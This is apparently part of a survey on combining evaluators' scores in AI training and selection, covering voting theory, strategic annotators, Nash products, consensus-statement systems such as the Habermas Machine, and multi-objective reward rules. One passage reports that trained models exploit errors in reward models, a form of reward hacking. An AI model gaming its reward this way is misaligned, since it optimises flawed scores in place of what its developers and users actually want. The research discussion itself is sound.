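
The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to any rule that accepts all possible preferences, always returns exactly one output, and has at least three outputs that could win. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, which always gives one particular evaluator its favourite among the possible winners, some evaluator can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting. The theorem also applies when evaluators report utilities instead of rankings.

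Two rules avoid it, each by giving up one of the other conditions. A majority vote between two fixed outputs gives nobody a reason to lie, but it ignores every other output. Picking an evaluator at random and returning its favourite output also gives nobody a reason to lie. In the running example, this returns A two thirds of the time and D one third, so it never returns the compromise B.

A finished reward model has no motive to misreport, but the people who supply its training data or the company that builds it may. To tell the exact lie in the example, evaluator 3 must also know roughly how the others will score the same candidates. Annotators who label data months before those candidates exist can't know this, so they can only exaggerate in more general ways.

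### Strategic feedback in training

Such general exaggeration can still work. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators may have reason to misreport their preferences because a pooled reward model acts like a Borda count. In the earlier example, where 60% rank three responses X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, Y's average win rate is 70% and X's is 60%, so Y comes first. If more than a third of the majority pretend to prefer Z to Y, Y's win rate falls below 60% and X comes first.

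Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem when a system fits a separate linear reward to each of k labelers. They show that a single strategic labeler can make the policy chosen by Zhong and colleagues' method almost arbitrarily bad in average utility. In their example, one labeler disagrees strongly with all the others and gains great influence over the policy by exaggerating its preference for a feature that nobody cares about.

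They also prove that, with k labelers, a method that never rewards misreporting achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, however much data it has. With 100 labelers, that is at most 1%. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one labeler or consider only two fixed options. If it follows one labeler, everyone else may want the opposite, and if it considers only two options, both may be almost worthless. Real preferences usually overlap much more than in these cases, so the typical loss may be far smaller.

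Their partial remedy takes the median of the labelers' weights on each feature. For example, if five labelers give politeness weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3. Raising the last weight to 100 raises the mean from 4 to 22 but leaves the median at 3. The method then chooses a policy that does well under a cautious estimate of these medians. Under further assumptions, what a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons per labeler. The shortfall from the best average utility is on the order of

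√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring logarithms and factors that measure how well the data cover the possible policies. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second, so n must grow faster than k² for the shortfall to vanish.

The main weakness of this remedy is that it assumes the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. A policy might make answers more polite without making them less accurate, but it can't always make them both shorter and more complete. Taking medians also doesn't solve the problem for the Nash product, because Kleine Buening and colleagues aim to maximise average utility.

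DecompR gives more weight to travellers with harder requirements, so a traveller could gain influence by presenting mild preferences as strict ones. Fixing the weights in advance prevents the judge from changing them between candidates, but it doesn't stop travellers from exaggerating the preferences the weights are based on.

### A floor on utilities

A simple way to limit the effect of errors and lies is to replace every normalised utility below some floor d with d. With a floor of 0.1, a utility measured as 0, 0.05 or 0.1 has the same effect on the product. An error of 0.05 in one utility can then raise the product by at most 50% or lower it by at most a third.

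The floor's drawback is that it also weakens the veto at zero. A gives the evaluators normalised utilities of 1, 1 and 0, so the floor raises its product from 0 to d. B's product stays at 0.216 as long as d is no more than 0.4, so A beats B once d exceeds 0.216. The table shows how the floor affects evaluator 3's lie about B.

| Floor d | Winner with honest scores | Winner if evaluator 3 scores B at −2 |
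|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1125 | B | C |
| Between 0.1125 and 0.216 | B | A |
| Between 0.216 and 0.4 | A | A |

With a floor between 0.1125 and 0.216, the lie backfires because it selects A, evaluator 3's least favourite output. But evaluator 3 can still lie by overrating C. Scoring C at 2 raises C's product to 0.25, which beats B's 0.216 and also beats A for any floor below 0.25.

A floor can also make the rule return the worse of two outputs. With d at 0.1, outputs that give an evaluator 0 and 0.1 count the same, so they tie if the other evaluators' utilities are the same for both. Adding a constant c to every normalised utility avoids this, because a higher utility then always increases the product. This is equivalent to lowering every evaluator's disagreement point by the same fraction of its range. In the running example, B then wins with honest scores until c reaches about 2.33, and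 evaluator 3's lie about B backfires once c is above about 0.26. The range of safe values is much wider than with the floor, although overrating C still works.

The choice of d or c determines how much other evaluators' gains can make up for one evaluator's gain of zero. Under a floor, lowering one evaluator's gain from its maximum to zero multiplies the product by d. If d is 0.1, the other evaluators' combined product must be more than ten times as large to compensate. A developer may accept that for a style checker, but an evaluator that detects dangerous doses still needs a separate minimum score.

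## Experiments and systems that aggregate evaluators' scores

Developers have used sums, products, minimums and voting rules to pick generated texts and to train models. In most of these systems, they changed several things at once, so a system's success is often weak evidence for its aggregation rule.

### Choosing consensus statements by predicted welfare

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that let its developers change the rule for combining scores after training. The researchers asked groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom for written opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters read a group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate consensus statements. A reward model then predicted how much each member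 would agree with each statement, based on that member's opinion. The rule, a welfare function, combined the predictions for each statement into a single value, and the system showed the group the statement with the highest value.

The welfare functions belong to the α family but use an average instead of a sum, which does not change the ranking of statements. Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that the predicted utilities were cardinal and comparable between people.

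Their main experiments used the average. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the system's statements to those from the same model without fine-tuning. On 40.8% of the questions that had divided a group, every member at least mildly agreed with one of the system's statements. The statements also depended on whose opinions the model read. When the researchers left out some members' opinions without telling them, those members rated the statement about half a point lower than the others did.

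Much of this success came from the generator. Picking the best of 16 statements gave a smaller improvement over showing a single statement from the same fine-tuned model. The researchers compare the size of this improvement to the main system's 59% win rate against a version built on a much smaller model.

A further experiment compared the average, the product and the minimum as rules for selecting statements. The researchers then calculated all three measures of welfare from the ratings that participants actually gave. Each rule's statements should have scored highest on its own measure, but none did. The only difference distinguishable from chance was that the average's statements had a higher minimum rating than the minimum rule's, the opposite of the intended result.

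### Why the choice of rule made no difference

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the rules had similar effects because choosing by the average already raised the lowest rating. This is plausible because all the candidates were consensus statements written by a model that had read every opinion. For the rules to disagree, the candidates must include something like one statement with ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 1 and another with four ratings of 5. The first has the larger sum (22 to 20), but the second has the larger product (625 to 343) and the larger minimum (5 to 1). A generator trained to find agreement may rarely write a statement like the first.

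Another possible explanation is the scale of the predicted utilities. The reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, which don't determine a zero point for each person's scores. The zero points affect how statements rank by the product or the minimum of those scores, but not by the sum.

For example, suppose statement P has predicted utilities of 3 and 1 for two people, and statement Q has 2 and 1.6. The sum selects P, while the product and the minimum select Q. If we add 2 to all of the second person's scores, P has 3 and 3, and Q has 2 and 3.6, so all three rules select P. The network may have learned a sensible baseline for each person, but its training didn't require one. The researchers describe no normalisation or disagreement point in their method that would supply one.

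The ratings were also noisy. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers excluded about 31% of participants from the evaluations because their two sets of ratings differed too much. A group's lowest remaining rating may therefore not have come from its least satisfied member. Noise affects the minimum more than the average, because the minimum depends on one person's rating.

For these reasons, the null result is only weak evidence that the rules are interchangeable. Bakker and colleagues conclude only that their data don't show that different welfare functions lead to different behaviour. Judged by the predicted scores, the sum always selects a Pareto-efficient statement, and so does the product if all the scores are positive. The product's scale invariance is of little use here because it removes the need to know the scores' units, and the missing information is their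 zero points.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine avoids the problem of differing score scales by keeping only the order of each participant's predicted scores. Tessler and colleagues introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). A language model writes candidate statements, and the Schulze method uses the participants' predicted rankings to choose one. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the language model writes revised statements in response.

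The Schulze method handles majority cycles by comparing chains of majorities. Suppose that, of nine participants, seven prefer P to Q, six prefer Q to R, and five prefer R to P. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. The chain from P through Q to R has a strength of 6, which beats the direct majority of 5 for R over P, so P finishes above R. P's majority of 7 over Q beats the chain from Q through R to P, which has a strength of 5, so P also finishes above Q and wins.

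The method needs no zero point or unit, and it never selects a statement if every participant ranks the same other statement higher. It is independent of clones, which is useful when a generator writes many paraphrases, as long as each predicted ranking keeps the paraphrases next to one another. But it violates contraction independence. If we remove Q, which lost, R beats P by five votes to four.

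In the running example, the Schulze method selects A whatever evaluator 3's scores are, because evaluators 1 and 2 both rank it first.

The study had 5,734 participants. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that participants found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues show that groups were less divided after the process, and that reading one another's opinions alone didn't have this effect.

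These comparisons test the whole system, so they can't show whether the Schulze method chose better statements than a sum or a product would have. The successful statements incorporated dissenting views as well as the majority's. A majority-based vote doesn't ensure this, so it was probably due in large part to the generator, which received every opinion as input, and to the round of criticism.

### Criticism of the Habermas Machine

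In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Carter Blair and Kate Larson object that the machine pursues fairness only after a language model has written the options. This gives the model agenda power, which a fair vote can't remove. Their own search methods produced statements that suited the least satisfied participant better, though mainly on the measure they optimised.

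Other critics question whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, optimisation target and aggregation method each builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post on the website of the computing magazine CACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

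These objections matter most if the statement settles a question. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) treats the machine's outputs as proposals that participants may revise or reject. It suggests that the system could also report where a group agrees and where it still disagrees, and leave the disagreement to a vote or a negotiation. In the running example, such a report could show that evaluator 3 opposes A, which the group could not learn from the Schulze winner alone.

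*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine looks for common ground among participants who already know the issue and does not inform them. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that people's time is now the bottleneck, because participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This would save participants effort, but the representatives' errors about what people want could go uncorrected for longer.

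### A product of win probabilities

Products of utilities can also appear in training under another name. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless, using a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each property. They count a response as good on a property if an annotator would prefer it to a reference response. Writing s(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and cᵢ for the reference's reward on property i, they combine the rewards as

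U(y) = Σ log s(rᵢ(y) − cᵢ).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, s(rᵢ(y) − cᵢ) is the probability pᵢ(y) that the annotator prefers y to the reference. Therefore

U(y) = log Π pᵢ(y),

and maximising U means maximising a product of utilities that all lie between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues justify the product on grounds of probability, not fairness. If the judgements on each property are independent given the prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on every property. This assumption fails for two reward models trained on nearly the same data. If each gives a probability of 0.8 and they always agree, the probability that both judge the response good is 0.8, but the product is 0.64.

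A response as good as the reference gets a probability of 0.5, and only a response certain to lose to it would get 0, so the reference is not a disagreement point in Nash's sense. The table applies the rule to the running example. It treats the raw scores as Bradley–Terry scores and uses the unaligned model's answer, which scores 1, 1.5 and −0.5, as the reference. The last column multiplies the gains over that answer, as the Nash product does. A dash marks an output that at least one evaluator scores below the reference.

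| Output | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Product of probabilities | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.177 | — |
| B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.457 | 1.52 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.461 | 1.80 |
| D | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.094 | — |

C wins under both rules, but by a much smaller margin with probabilities. A can still be chosen even though evaluator 3 prefers the reference to it, so this product gives no evaluator a strict veto.

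The rule also lacks scale invariance. Halving all of evaluator 3's scores, including its score for the reference, makes B win by 0.446 to 0.431. The scores would shrink this way if evaluator 3's annotators kept the same preferences but answered less consistently. But the rule satisfies contraction independence if the references don't depend on the menu. It is also Pareto efficient on the learned scores, because a higher reward on any property raises the product.

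The choice of reference determines how the rule behaves. When a response is far below the reference, log s(t) is close to t, so the rule approximately adds the raw rewards. When a response is far above it, log s(t) is close to 0, so further improvement hardly counts. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, and another does so 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the product of the win rates is 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

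### Results for helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues compared their rule with a weighted sum of the two raw rewards. They tried nine weights for the sum and reported the best-performing ones, which makes the comparison fairly generous to the sum. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median response on both properties.

The product did better than the weighted sum in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N sampling with up to 191 candidates, where the two methods differ only in how they rank finished responses. In reinforcement learning, the difference was largest after heavy training, when the weighted sum's results deteriorated. The researchers show these gains only in graphs. They attribute the advantage under light training to the fact that a high product requires success on both properties, and much of the later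 advantage to the model exploiting errors in the rewards less. Once a reward far exceeds its reference, raising it further adds almost nothing to the combined score, so the model gains less by inflating it.

The measure of success suits the product of the rewards, since it also requires a response to do well on both properties. The minimum of suitably scaled rewards might have done as well, but the study did not test it. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the two that guided training, so it may share some of their errors.

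In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting a reference reward without the log-sigmoid did not help. The choice of reference also mattered. Applying the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of 0, which has no particular meaning for a Bradley–Terry score, gave worse results than using the raw reward. The experiment with both properties instead used estimated quantiles of the original model's rewards on each prompt, such as the median, so one bad sample on the final menu can't change the references.

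Training with this reward maximises the average logarithm of the product, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This objective therefore measures fairness after an output is drawn, and the trained policy doesn't have the Nash lottery's guarantee that no group can do better with its share of the probability.

### A geometric mean for shopping recommendations

*OneTrans-GSR* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies scores to train ByteDance's system for choosing what to show online shoppers. For each request during training, the system samples 32 slates, which are ordered lists of products, videos, livestreams and advertisements. Reward models score the slates on clicks, orders, sales value and the chance that the customer buys again within 14 days. For the first three objectives, the system averages three reward models' scores and subtracts a small penalty for disagreement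 between them.

It then range-normalises each objective over the 32 slates, raises any normalised score below 0.0001 to that floor, and calculates

R = Π gᵥ^wᵥ,

where gᵥ is the resulting score on objective v and the positive weights wᵥ sum to 1. The lowest score among the 32 samples acts as each objective's disagreement point, so one unusually bad slate can change how the others compare.

The floor prevents a strict veto, but how much a lowest score reduces the result also depends on the weights. If all four weights were 1/4, a slate with the lowest score on one objective and the highest on the other three would get 0.0001^(1/4), which is 0.1. If the low-scoring objective had a weight of only 0.1, the result would be 0.40. When the developers tune the weights, they also change how close each objective comes to having a veto.

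Finally, the system normalises R within the group of 32 slates, as in GRPO. A product, its logarithm and its geometric mean all select the same output when only one is chosen, but they can have different effects in training, which also uses the sizes of the rewards. The table shows the advantages for the running example, with equal weights and a floor of 0.0001 for both versions of the product.

| Output | Normalised sum | Geometric mean | Logarithm of the product |
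|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.04 | −0.90 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.79 | 1.21 | 0.93 |
| C | −0.35 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| D | −1.48 | −1.07 | −1.55 |

The sum would make A and B more probable, while both versions of the product would favour B and C. The geometric mean discourages A almost as strongly as D, but the logarithm hardly discourages A. Nash's axioms don't determine which version to use, because they identify the best outcome but not how much better it is than the others.

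### How the geometric mean compared with other methods

Cheng and colleagues compared their method with three others, using the same generator and reward models. Two of these, standard GRPO and Liu and colleagues' GDPO, add the rewards. The third, HERO, combines them another way. The table shows how much higher the reward models scored the generated slates than the slates the previous system had shown, averaged over three days.

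| Training method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| HERO | 7.7% | 24.9% | 13.1% |
| No reinforcement learning | 6.8% | 1.2% | −4.0% |

The geometric mean had the highest averages for orders and sales, but GDPO did much better on clicks. The results varied considerably from day to day. For sales value, the standard deviation was about 6 percentage points for the geometric mean and GRPO and 10.5 for GDPO. Cheng and colleagues say that these figures don't establish a statistically significant ranking of the methods. The methods also differ in more than whether they add or multiply scores. The comparison doesn't include a method that adds the same range-normalised scores, so it can't isolate the effect of multiplying them.

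The scores may also be a poor guide to actual sales. Training with a single reward model improved predicted sales value by 33.7%, compared with 28.7% for the three-model ensemble. But in a test with real customers, the single model raised sales per user by 1.41% and the ensemble raised them by 2.63%. So GRPO's lower predicted sales don't prove that using it would lead to lower actual sales.

The full system also increased value for advertisers by 2.06% and the repurchase rate by 2.03% in a week-long trial. It replaced the whole previous ranking system, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the geometric mean.

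Cheng and colleagues state that the geometric mean guarantees neither improvement on every objective nor Pareto optimality. One reason is that training covers many requests, and even maximizing the product exactly on each request can miss tradeoffs across requests that would improve every objective, as in the earlier example with coding and history prompts. The floor can also hide improvements in the worst scores. When serving customers, the system samples 32 slates and shows the one to which it assigns the highest probability, which may not be the one with the highest reward.

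### Objectives instead of people

Clicks, orders, sales and repurchases have no claim to fair treatment, so several arguments for the Nash product don't apply to this system. Nobody is wronged if a slate does nothing for clicks, and there is no moral reason to treat the metrics symmetrically. Including orders and sales value as separate factors may also count much the same thing twice, which the company can reasonably correct with unequal weights.

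A company's objectives are also easier to compare than the utilities of people with different values. The company could estimate how much an extra click or a repurchase adds to its long-term profit and then maximise a weighted sum. It could also test different weights on customers and measure the results. No such experiment can show how much one person's gain is worth in terms of another's loss. Maximising the product of the objectives is still useful to a company that doesn't trust its estimates of the weights, because it avoids slates that do very badly on one objective.

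The product also doesn't represent everyone the slate affects. Shoppers influence it only through what they click and buy, so a slate that wastes their time but sells well could score highly even if the product treats the four objectives fairly.

Some requirements are better left out of the product of scores. The system has business rules, such as limits on how close together similar items may appear. When Cheng and colleagues used a separate reward to encourage compliance, slates broke the rules on mixing types of content 3.08% of the time. Removing that reward and applying the rules while generating each slate reduced this to 0.11%. Predicted sales value was slightly lower, but the difference was well within the daily variation. This supports setting a separate minimum score for an evaluator that detects dangerous doses, instead of relying on a large exponent in the product.

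### Testing the rules directly

Of these experiments, only Bakker and colleagues' compared a sum, a product and a minimum using ratings from the people concerned. A more informative test would start with candidates that the three rules rank differently. It could add statements written for individual participants to the usual consensus statements, so that the candidates offer a real choice between pleasing most people and satisfying everyone. Participants could also rate a refusal or a fixed reference answer, and that rating would serve as the zero point for the product.

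How often the two rules disagree determines how many prompts such a test needs. If people prefer the product's choice to the sum's 60% of the time, researchers need roughly a hundred prompts on which the rules differ for a 95% confidence interval to typically exclude an even split. If the rules differ on 10% of prompts, finding that many takes about a thousand prompts. At the 1.5% rate that Moore and colleagues found in the Value Kaleidoscope data, it would take more than 6,000. Calculating the rules' choices takes little computation once the scores exist, so participants need to rate only the outputs on which the rules disagree.

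The choice of success measure can also determine in advance which rule wins. Scoring by average rating favours the sum, scoring by lowest rating favours the minimum, and requiring good results on every property favours a product over a sum. Bakker and colleagues dealt with this by judging every rule on all three kinds of welfare. Asking participants which statement they would accept on the group's behalf would add a measure that doesn't come from any of the formulas.
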